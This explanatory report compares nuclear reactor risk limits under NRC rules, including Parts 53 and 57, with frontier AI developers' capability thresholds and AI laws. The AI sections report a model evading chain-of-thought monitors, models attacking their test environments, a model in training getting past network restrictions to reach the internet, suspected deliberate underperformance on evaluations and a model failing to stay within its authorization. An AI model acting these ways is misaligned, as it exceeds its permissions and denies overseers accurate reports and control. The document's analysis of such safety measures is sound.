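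Judging the increase also avoids part of the problem that led the NRC to restrict the use of PRA in 1979. An overestimate of how often the grid fails inflates the total and the increase in the same proportion, but it doesn't make a harmless change look dangerous. Other errors can still hide a real increase. An analyst who left shared failures out of the model would have calculated no increase from using a single maintenance crew.

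For this reason the staff call the boundaries between the bands indicative, and deliberately drew them as blurred lines. The closer a request comes to a boundary, the more closely technical reviewers and managers examine it. Only the NRC has this discretion, though. Operators in programmes that let them approve some of their own changes may not treat the guidelines as met if their result is over a boundary, and must bring the case to the NRC if they want to go ahead.

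Many small increases could still add up to a large one. A plant that added 0.9 in a million 50 times would raise its core damage frequency by 4.5 in 100,000, even though each increase stayed in the lowest band. The guide therefore includes tracking of cumulative changes. An earlier draft, which the NRC (1997) staff described to the commissioners, required the cumulative effect of increases to be small and not to "cause the NRC Safety Goals to be exceeded". The 2018 principle requires only that increases be small and consistent with the intent of the goals.

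### Land, neighbouring reactors and dangerous weeks

The main objection to core damage frequency is that it counts accidents regardless of how much harm they do. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl each count as one damaged core, though only Chernobyl left a large area uninhabitable. The health objectives don't include that loss because they count only deaths, and an evacuation can keep deaths low while people lose their homes and farms. Large early release frequency can also miss it, since a slow release can contaminate as much land as a fast one.

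The NRC has known about this gap for a long time. Its advisory committee discussed the loss of farmland and important aquifers in 1980, but proposed no limit because nobody yet had a sound basis for one. In a later paper for the commissioners, NRC staff cited Chernobyl as evidence that environmental damage can do major harm to society when a core is damaged and the containment fails (NRC, 1998). Canada, Finland and Sweden address the gap more directly by limiting how often a plant may release more than a set amount of caesium-137, which keeps land unusable for decades.

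The NRC says it relies on more than the core damage figure. An accident generally has to damage the core and get past the containment before it can contaminate much land, so limits on those two steps also limit how often contamination happens. If each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, and the containment fails in one in ten of those cases, a country with 100 reactors would expect one such accident in 1,000 years. NRC staff also require operators to preserve the containment and other barriers when they change a plant, and do not accept risk estimates alone as proof of this. These are good reasons to expect contamination to be rare, but they set no limit on how much land a single accident may contaminate.

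The second gap is that core damage frequency covers one reactor at a time, so it doesn't show whether several reactors at a site would fail together. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, one tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors. A site might have four reactors, each with a core damage frequency of 5 in 100,000 per year. If their accidents are unrelated, one reactor is damaged about every 5,000 years, and the other three are available to help. If the same flood damages all four whenever there is an accident, that happens about every 20,000 years. The operator would report 5 in 100,000 per reactor in both cases.

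The health objectives refer to the risk near "a nuclear power plant", but a person living beside four reactors is exposed to the risk from all of them. If "plant" means the whole site, the caution in the Surry derivation covers some of the difference, since five reactors at the core damage limit would together reach 5 in 10,000, the figure before rounding. The margin for prompt deaths is much smaller. Two reactors at the early release limit would exceed the objective under the staff's worst-case assumptions. Regulatory Guide 1.174 requires operators to maintain defences against shared failures, but its examples are about components and barriers within a plant.

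The health objectives are yearly averages, so a plant can also meet them despite short periods of high risk. The same NRC staff paper suggested that a separate goal might be appropriate for such periods. Its example was *mid-loop operation*, when operators of a pressurised water reactor lower the cooling water during a shutdown. If the risk were 50 times higher than normal for one week, that week would add about as much risk as the other 51 combined. The plant's annual risk would roughly double but could still be below the limit.

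## What did regulators do when a reactor had no equivalent of core damage?

Core damage frequency is an incomplete measure of risk even at large water-cooled reactors, and several companies now want to build reactors for which it means little or nothing.

The NRC's definition of core damage describes a core that loses its cooling water, overheats and oxidises. In a molten salt reactor, however, the fuel circulates as a hot liquid during normal operation. In its response to public comments on new licensing rules, the NRC (2026) accepted that core damage may have no meaningful definition for such a reactor.

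Other designs use fuel made of many tiny grains, each with a ceramic coating that holds in the radioactive material. A few coatings leak from the start and more fail as the temperature rises, so there is no obvious point at which the core becomes "damaged". An analyst who defined core damage as the failure of 1 percent of the coatings would get a very different frequency from one who chose 10 percent.

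A 5-megawatt microreactor may have solid fuel that can melt, but Surry Unit 1, the plant behind the NRC's limits, has about 490 times its thermal power. Suppose the danger to a neighbour shrinks in proportion. The chance that an accident kills that neighbour falls from 4 in 1,000 to about 8 in a million, and the cancer objective of 2 in a million a year would then allow core damage once every four years. Nobody would license a plant like that. But holding it to 1 in 10,000 would be about 2,400 times stricter than the objective needs. (This is a crude estimate, partly because people may live much closer to a microreactor.)

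*Risk Metrics*, from the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, lists several possible replacements for core damage. Engineers could define damage separately for each design, broaden the definition of core damage to cover every design, or calculate the radiation dose at the site boundary instead. Separate definitions stay close to equipment that engineers can test, but the resulting frequencies measure different things for different designs. A dose means the same thing at any reactor, but it comes later in the accident and is harder to estimate.

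### Licensing basis events and the frequency-consequence target

A company that applies for a reactor licence must show how the plant would respond to *licensing basis events*, a list of possible accidents and lesser upsets. Some of these are *design basis accidents*, which engineers use to decide what the most important safety equipment must be able to do. For these accidents, the analyst assumes that only equipment in the top safety class works and checks that the plant still reaches a safe state.

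For decades regulators chose the accidents largely by judgment and from experience with water-cooled reactors. NEI 18-04, a 2019 guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, gives other designs a more systematic method. Analysts use a PRA to find the event sequences and group similar ones together. For each group they estimate how often it would happen per plant-year and what dose a person at the site boundary would receive over 30 days. They then sort the groups by frequency and plot each one on a chart against a *frequency-consequence target*, a line that allows a larger dose as events become rarer:

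| Class in NEI 18-04 | Frequency per plant-year | Target dose at the site boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | More than 1 in 100 | 1 rem, and less for events expected more than once in ten years |
| Design basis event | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | Rises from 1 to 25 rem |
| Beyond design basis event | 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10 million | Rises from 25 to 750 rem |

A rem is a unit of radiation dose. Americans receive roughly 0.6 rem a year from all sources, and 750 rem in a short time is usually fatal.

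In a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor with coated-particle fuel, a pipe leaks the cooling gas once in 50 years, and the backup cooling then fails one time in 20. When both happen, some of the coatings fail in the heat, and a person at the site boundary receives 0.5 rem. The frequency is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 a year, which makes this a design basis event. Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so the target at that frequency is 5 rem, midway between 1 and 25 on a logarithmic scale. The dose is a tenth of the target.

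If the company left out the backup cooling, the same release would happen once in 50 years. It would then count as an anticipated occurrence with a target of 1 rem, and the margin would shrink from tenfold to twofold. The company could also analyse the leak as a design basis accident, in which case how often it happens would not matter. The analyst would assume that the backup cooling fails, unless it belongs to the top safety class, and compare the dose with a fixed 25 rem.

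The NRC approved the method in December 2019. Designers use the target to see how much margin they have and which equipment matters most, but the NRC does not treat it as a line between acceptable and unacceptable events.

Judging events one at a time can also miss a large total risk. Ten different accidents could each have a frequency of 5 in 10 million and a fatal dose of 750 rem. Each would be exactly on the target, but together they would give a neighbour ten times the risk that the prompt-death objective allows. Companies that follow NEI 18-04 therefore also compare the whole plant's risk with the health objectives. According to White, they did so to help classify events and equipment, and no regulation required them to meet the objectives.

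One commenter on the new rules called the frequency classes arbitrary because nobody can verify very low frequencies from experience. The NRC replied that the classes came from a well-established method, which is true but doesn't answer the objection. An event with a frequency of 5 in 10 million per year happens on average once every two million years, so analysts can only classify it using a model.

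### The dispute over Part 53

NEI 18-04 left most of the older regulations in force, and many of those assume a water-cooled reactor. A company with another design had to comply with them or ask for exemptions. The NRC has issued construction permits for test and research reactors this way, to Kairos Power and Abilene Christian University. White thinks the approach would be slow and unpredictable for many applicants, because the staff's idea of an acceptable exemption can change from one case to the next. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write an optional set of rules that would work for any reactor technology. These became Part 53 of the NRC's regulations.

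The NRC staff planned to build on the agency's existing safety goals. Their drafts from 2020 onwards would have made the quantitative health objectives binding for the first time. These objectives were a natural choice because a neighbour's risk of death means the same thing whatever fuel a reactor uses. But showing compliance would in effect have required a detailed PRA, and White objected that this excluded simpler ways of demonstrating safety.

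Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, had a different objection. He told Power Magazine that the health objectives were unworkable in a performance-based rule, which sets an outcome and leaves the method open. He considered it a major legal flaw that the draft treated them as a real-time requirement, according to the magazine's *NRC Sets Stage for Advanced Nuclear with New Part 53 Rule*. An operator cannot measure its neighbours' added risk of cancer the way it can measure radiation at its fence.

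The staff kept the objectives in the draft they sent to the commissioners in March 2023. All four commissioners voted against making the objectives a licensing requirement, and each gave the staff separate instructions on risk metrics. David Wright, later the NRC's chairman, wanted each applicant to define its own metric, which could be the health objectives, core damage frequency, one of the release frequencies, or something new that the applicant could justify.

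The commission's joint direction, made public on 4 March 2024, largely followed that idea. Applicants would have to propose "a comprehensive plant risk metric (or set of metrics)" and describe how they would show that the design met it. Christopher Hanson, then the chair, said the result should be consistent with the 1986 safety goals, "but you get to propose what your metric will be." The commissioners also removed a second, more traditional route through Part 53 that had not required an overall risk standard, so every company that used the new rules would need a metric.

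The NRC published the proposed rule in October 2024 and received 152 submissions, which it divided into 915 comments. The commission affirmed the final version on 25 March 2026, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The rule took effect on 29 April, according to the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

### What the final rule requires

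The central provision, in the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53*, covers events other than design basis accidents. It requires the applicant's analysis to include "comprehensive risk metrics that satisfy associated risk performance objectives", and the objectives must be acceptable to the NRC and provide "an appropriate level of safety". The metric replaces the reference event and the objective replaces the balance point, but the provision gives no number for either.

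The three frequency classes have no numerical boundaries either. Part 53 renames them anticipated, unlikely and very unlikely event sequences. Unlikely sequences are not expected in the plant's lifetime but are "infrequent rather than rare". Applicants propose the boundaries between the classes and the criteria for judging the events in each.

The final text does keep a numerical dose limit for design basis accidents. A person at the edge of the site must not receive more than 25 rem in any two hours after the release begins. The same limit applies to a person at the outer edge of the surrounding low-population zone during the whole time the radioactive cloud is passing. One commenter pointed out that the Environmental Protection Agency advises sheltering or evacuating people at a projected dose of 1 to 5 rem, and asked how 25 could be safe. The NRC answered that 25 rem is a design tool,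 kept for consistency with its other regulations, and not a dose it considers acceptable for the public.

Part 53 also does not require risk metrics to come from a PRA. After comments from industry, the NRC changed the text to let applicants use a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations", or a combination of the two. The analysis must still cover human errors, equipment failures and outside hazards such as earthquakes, and the operator must update it at least every five years. Defence in depth remains a separate requirement.

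The new rule, Part 53, is better than a core damage limit in one respect, because a core damage limit covers one reactor at a time. Part 53 defines a plant as one or more reactors and the facilities they share, and designers must consider the number of reactors, the stores of waste and any common systems.

The NRC removed another number at the last stage. The proposed rule would have required a company to get approval for any change that reduced a safety margin by a set amount, which one commenter gave as 25 percent. The commenter warned that a fixed threshold would encourage companies to adjust the margins they claimed so that later changes never triggered a review. The NRC agreed that a specific figure could cause problems and left the matter to guidance.

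### Flexibility and comparability

People who agree on little else complained about the freedom to choose a metric. Edwin Lyman, commenting for the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the requirement subjective and argued that it would complicate the NRC's aim of making new reactors about as safe as existing ones. Another commenter wanted the NRC to publish numbers for acceptable risk.

Some supporters of new reactors also objected. One wrote that the NRC had needed years of research and several layers of approval to develop its own metrics, so it was unrealistic to expect a company to develop one within a single licence application. After the rule was final, the Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticised the rule for not clearly defining "safe enough" and for introducing the new metrics without a baseline.

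The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which published White's paper, wanted to keep the requirement as a way to show that new plants are as safe as existing ones. It also asked the NRC to accept qualitative metrics. These would suit a very simple reactor whose safety depends on a physical property such as natural cooling, but they would make it even harder to compare plants.

*Fission for Algorithms*, a report by Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf for the AI Now Institute, made a wider criticism in November 2025, after the comment period had closed. It argues that governments are weakening nuclear safety regulation to supply electricity to AI data centres quickly. If the report is right about the pressure to approve plants, a rule that leaves the limit open is more worrying, because the staff who judge each proposed metric will face that pressure too.

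The NRC had already received the narrower complaints about vagueness, and it gave three main answers:

- The health objectives are still an acceptable choice, so no company has to invent a metric.
- The metric is one element among many, and no single requirement decides whether a plant is safe enough.
- The rules establish the safety of each reactor independently, and the NRC does not intend them to do so by comparing reactors.

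These answers guard fairly well against a plainly lenient metric. For example, the hypothetical water-cooled reactor with two backup generators met the core damage limit but missed the large release limit by a factor of seven. Its owner might propose using core damage frequency alone. The NRC could refuse, and even if it agreed, the plant would still have to pass the 25 rem test and meet the defence-in-depth requirements.

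Safety objectives that differ by reactor design are hard to compare. Suppose one company promises that a tenth of its coated particles will fail together less than once in 100,000 years, and another promises that its molten salt will leak less than once in 10,000 years. The NRC might reasonably accept both, but a member of the public could not tell which plant was safer. To rank them, somebody would have to convert both promises into doses or deaths, which is the calculation the health objectives would have required. An outsider would also struggle to notice if the NRC accepted a slightly weaker objective each time.

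The companies wanted Part 53 so they could avoid negotiating exemptions case by case, but they may now have to negotiate over metrics instead.

The NRC's draft guide *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, issued for comment in August 2026, describes approaches that the agency's staff would accept. One commenter on Part 53 had predicted that companies would default to the health objectives. The NRC disagreed that they would need to, but if most of them do, their plants will be comparable again even though no rule requires it. Fixed numbers may also return through the new licensing rules that the NRC has proposed for reactors in general, as part of a wider revision of its regulations. A draft guide for those rules would set definite thresholds for sorting events.

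### Part 57 and the 1 rem test

Kairos Power asked the NRC to drop the health objectives for any design that could keep the dose at the site boundary below 1 rem in an accident. The NRC declined, saying that Part 53 did not require anyone to use the objectives. But on 1 May 2026 it proposed a separate set of rules, Part 57, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), which begins with almost the same test Kairos had suggested.

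A reactor qualifies for Part 57 if a person outside the site would receive no more than 1 rem over the whole course of a severe accident, and if the reactor contains no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium. A large water-cooled reactor holds several times as much. The NRC did not define these reactors by their power, because a larger reactor that cools itself without pumps or operators may be safer than a smaller one that depends on them. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* says that designs that fail either condition must use another set of rules.

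The three approaches leave different things open:

| Rules | What the analyst calculates | Limit | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals for water-cooled reactors | Core damage frequency | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | The NRC |
| Part 53 | The applicant's metric | The applicant's objective | The applicant, with the NRC's approval |
| Part 57 (proposed) | Dose in a severe accident | 1 rem, plus 10 tonnes of fuel | The NRC |

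Part 57's test is a severity threshold with no frequency attached. If even the worst accident does little harm, nobody has to estimate whether it happens once in 10,000 years or once in a million. This avoids the least reliable part of a PRA. Every applicant also has to meet the same two numbers.

Probability still matters when the applicant chooses which accident to analyse. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, the applicant can use either a *maximum hypothetical accident*, which is deliberately pessimistic, or a *maximum credible accident*, which leaves out assumptions that are physically unrealistic or excessively conservative. Ruling out an accident as not credible can mean judging it too unlikely to consider, without stating how unlikely it is.

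Devanney, in *Part 57*, calls the dose test "an exercise in probability manipulation" and expects companies to hire PRA specialists who can produce the right result, partly by moving the site boundary. The law firm Pillsbury also expects the boundary and the amount of radioactive material that could escape to affect whether a project qualifies. If the dose at the fence is 2.5 rem and doubling the distance cuts it to about a third, a company can pass with the same reactor by buying more land. This is only partly manipulation, because people who live further away are safer. The fuel limit is much harder to get around, because an inspector can check the quantity of fuel without a risk model.

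Leaving out frequency matters more if companies build many of these reactors, as Part 57 is meant to encourage. By the usual rule of thumb, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose, 1 rem gives a person about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal cancer later in life. (Devanney rejects that assumption.) A single reactor could give its nearest neighbour 1 rem once every 250 years and still meet the cancer objective of 2 in a million a year. For ten such reactors on one site to meet it together, each could do so only once every 2,500 years. Both conditions apply to each reactor separately, so neither limits the combined risk from a site.

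Part 57 had reached the comment stage by 15 June 2026, when attorneys general from nine states and the District of Columbia filed joint comments on it (State Attorneys General, 2026).

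## What thresholds do AI developers and AI laws use now?

AI developers choose their own thresholds and mostly judge for themselves whether a model has crossed them. By contrast, a reactor company may propose its own measure of risk under Part 53, but the NRC has to accept it. Twelve companies published AI safety frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The best-known frameworks rely on capability thresholds.

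*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on "the unique challenge of preparing for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged". AI developers have to write thresholds for models that don't exist yet, so they can't look up failure rates the way a reactor engineer can look up how often pumps fail to start. Instead, they describe an ability in advance and test each new model for it.

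### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an area of capability only if it can describe a plausible path from the model to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that nobody could cause in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

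OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability that leads to the harm. The NRC used core damage for a similar reason, since its staff could calculate it more reliably than deaths. But OpenAI's condition leaves out dangers that nobody can test for properly yet. OpenAI puts some of these, such as a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, in a separate group for further research.

Three areas meet all the conditions, and each has two thresholds. A capability is *High* if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and *Critical* if it opens an unprecedented one.

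| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish with lab equipment and no human |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without a human, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal |
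| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining five times the 2024 pace of progress for several months |

OpenAI uses tests written by specialists to judge whether a model has reached the threshold for helping a novice make a biological weapon. The tests cover five stages of the work, from the first idea to the release of the pathogen, and include questions about fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker may find a way around the refusals.

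For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have the ability being tested. If the threshold is 70 percent, a score of 74 isn't enough by itself to classify a new model as High. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can classify the model as High based on everything it has seen or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a laboratory study. A score of 66 wouldn't rule out the ability, because OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to get results out of a model.

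If the model reaches the High capability threshold, OpenAI needs safeguards before it can release it. Staff list the ways someone could use the model to cause the harm, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure whether each safeguard works and what result would be good enough. They might train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor for suspicious use, or give access only to people they trust. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, who decide. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

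OpenAI's framework uses the phrase "sufficiently minimize" instead of a balance point. It specifies fairly precisely which abilities trigger safeguards, but not how much risk OpenAI will accept once they are in place. Staff must report the "residual risk" of each release, but the framework sets no limit to compare it with. The NRC's bands for changes to a reactor also have deliberately blurred edges, but each edge is centered on a number.

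Critical models need safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet written that standard in April 2025. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

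Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows much the same sequence. The company calls its thresholds critical capability levels and runs tests meant to warn it before a model reaches one. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the level for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons if it gives attackers help that results in additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm combines likelihood with consequence, so this wording is closer to a risk threshold than OpenAI's, although Google DeepMind gives no figure for it. Before the company releases a model that has reached a level, its governance bodies review a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

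### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI first had to use its Critical threshold in August 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it disclosed that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and began to monitor every use in which the model could act through tools. OpenAI took the cautious approach of applying the threshold before it had finished testing.

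OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both Astra's abilities and an earlier incident in July, when agents built on other OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. As part of the slowdown, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The safeguards also required a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much as the work it covered.

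On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the threshold, and described its evidence:

- Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training.
- It therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in the browser component V8. Astra did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
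- Experts then set Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped from the browser's protective sandbox, and in the operating system it turned an ordinary user account into one with full control.

The threshold refers to flaws of every severity in "many" hardened critical systems, and the experts' examples came from one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to judge whether those examples were typical. It decided against its commercial interest, but a company that wanted to release quickly could have concluded from the same wording and results that the threshold had not been met.

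OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company had planned for people misusing the model and for the model taking unauthorised actions. On misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests meant to trick it into cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters look for the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

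To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but finding no attacks in testing doesn't prove that the behaviour is absent. A model that misbehaves 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 100 tests without misbehaving.

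One of the protections, OpenAI's monitoring of the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), had become weaker. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

Because of the Critical threshold, OpenAI delayed Astra's release and added monitoring, more refusals and feature restrictions. The company based its decision to release Astra at all on its own judgement that the safeguards were sufficient, not on the threshold.

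It is also unclear whether OpenAI kept to its rule on halting development. It paused the work that did not meet the new controls and continued smaller training runs that did. OpenAI may have complied if suitable controls were in place by the time it formally rated the model Critical on 1 September. Outsiders cannot check this because the April 2025 framework has no Critical standard they could use, and on 18 August the company was still promising to "evolve" the document.

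### GPT-6.1 Astra and the decisions that followed

Later in September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

Neither reason is about a capability threshold. GPT-6 Astra had already reached Critical in cyber, and OpenAI had released it. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, OpenAI's complaint was about a safeguard, the model's own restraint, rather than the size of the hazard. The framework allows for such a complaint because a model that is High or Critical in any area needs a report on safeguards against misalignment, which can rely partly on the model reliably following instructions. A threshold may have made that report necessary, but the threshold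 didn't set a passing score for restraint.

OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days because a model in training got past network restrictions and reached the internet on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

OpenAI has since added more formal steps. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI has also started to use safety cases for training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it called them an aspiration and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

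It has applied the thresholds to at least three more models:

- **GPT-6 Cyber**, on 5 November. OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity and gave it to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported. The company said the model had helped to write working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.
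- **GPT-6.2 Sol**, on 17 November, rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry.
- **GPT-6.2 Astra**, on the same day, with the same two ratings. It was also the first model OpenAI had released at High for AI self-improvement.

In biology and cybersecurity, a High rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse before release. In self-improvement, it requires only security controls, such as protection against theft of the model, so GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating in that category gave OpenAI no reason to withhold it. OpenAI did add monitoring and containment for the model's use inside the company.

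The biology results for GPT-6.2 show how much a threshold depends on the tests used. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi writes that OpenAI's own tests found little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside firm, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and did worse on them than it could have. This is a guess, but OpenAI did report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. If he is right, a threshold based on such scores will trigger too late. Under its framework, OpenAI should respond to suspected underperformance by testing in a way that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities.

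### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's policy once tied release more tightly to capability. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or even store a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if Anthropic had put the stronger safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need still stronger ones. An earlier announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, restated a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which would require the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

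Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy sets out capability thresholds and the corresponding protections as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised regular Risk Reports on its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its own safety work.

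Anthropic gave two reasons. The first, as AI News summarised it, was that two years of experience had made the company less certain about when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The second was that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The disagreement over GPT-6.2's biology results supports the first reason. But uncertainty about a measurement is also a reason to stop earlier, and the NRC kept a "prudent margin" when its estimates were uncertain. The second reason is harder to answer, because one company's pause does little if another releases an equally dangerous model the following month. Yet every company can make the same argument. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let standards fall across the industry. OpenAI's framework has such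 a clause, although the company must announce any reduction in its safeguards and keep them stronger than the other developer's.

In April, Anthropic issued version 3.1, which defines its threshold for AI research more clearly, after readers had asked about the passage on AI doubling the rate of progress.

The thresholds still affect releases. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. That judgement affected which protections the model needed, but Anthropic could still release it with those protections.

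Even without the old pledge, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). So a company can pause without a rule requiring it, but outsiders lose the ability to predict when it will.

### What the laws leave to developers

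The three main laws on frontier AI all require developers to write their own criteria, and none sets a limit on how often a catastrophe may happen. The laws differ in how much a developer must justify and in what happens if it does not meet its own criteria.

The European Union asks for the most. Its AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", and providers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. For each systemic risk, a signatory to the Code has to write down how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable. It normally does this with *systemic risk tiers*, which work much like capability thresholds. The Code sets several conditions:

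- The signatory must define the tiers in terms of what the model can do, and may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk itself.
- The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
- The signatory must explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in its assessment.
- It must judge the risks together as well as one at a time.

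If the signatory finds the risks unacceptable, it must not keep developing, selling or using the model as it is. It has to make changes, such as adding safeguards or restricting the model, and then assess the risks again.

The condition about an unreached tier matters now that models are reaching the top of existing scales. OpenAI has no cyber threshold above Critical, and thezvi wondered whether it should add one. A signatory whose model reaches its top tier has to define a new tier or justify another kind of criterion.

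The requirement to judge risks together resembles the whole-plant check that reactor companies make under NEI 18-04. But a cyber tier and a biology tier seem hard to add up, because neither is a frequency. The Code also leaves more to the company than Part 53 does, because an AI company decides for itself whether a risk is acceptable and reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by numbers of casualties and dollars of damage. It must also cover models used only internally. The law doesn't specify where the thresholds should be or how much risk may remain after the developer applies its safeguards. A developer that materially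 changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to "halt further development", so the law gives developers a reason to word their frameworks vaguely, unless the authorities or the public press for firmer commitments.

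New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). The legislature first passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but the bill did not put a number on that limit. The final version follows California's approach, in which large developers publish a framework and describe thresholds they choose themselves.

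### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The laws rely on frameworks that companies write themselves, so much of their effect depends on what those frameworks contain. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, who work with the non-profit SaferAI, graded all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. For each of the 780 resulting scores, they gave quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, so readers can check the judgements.

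Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies, at 34 percent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

Every company scored below 25 percent on *risk tolerance*, the most risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Many of the thresholds used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Stelling and colleagues argue that without an explicit tolerance, a company reveals how much risk it accepts only through its choice of safeguards, which outsiders find hard to examine. They add that a written tolerance makes it obvious when the company later relaxes it.

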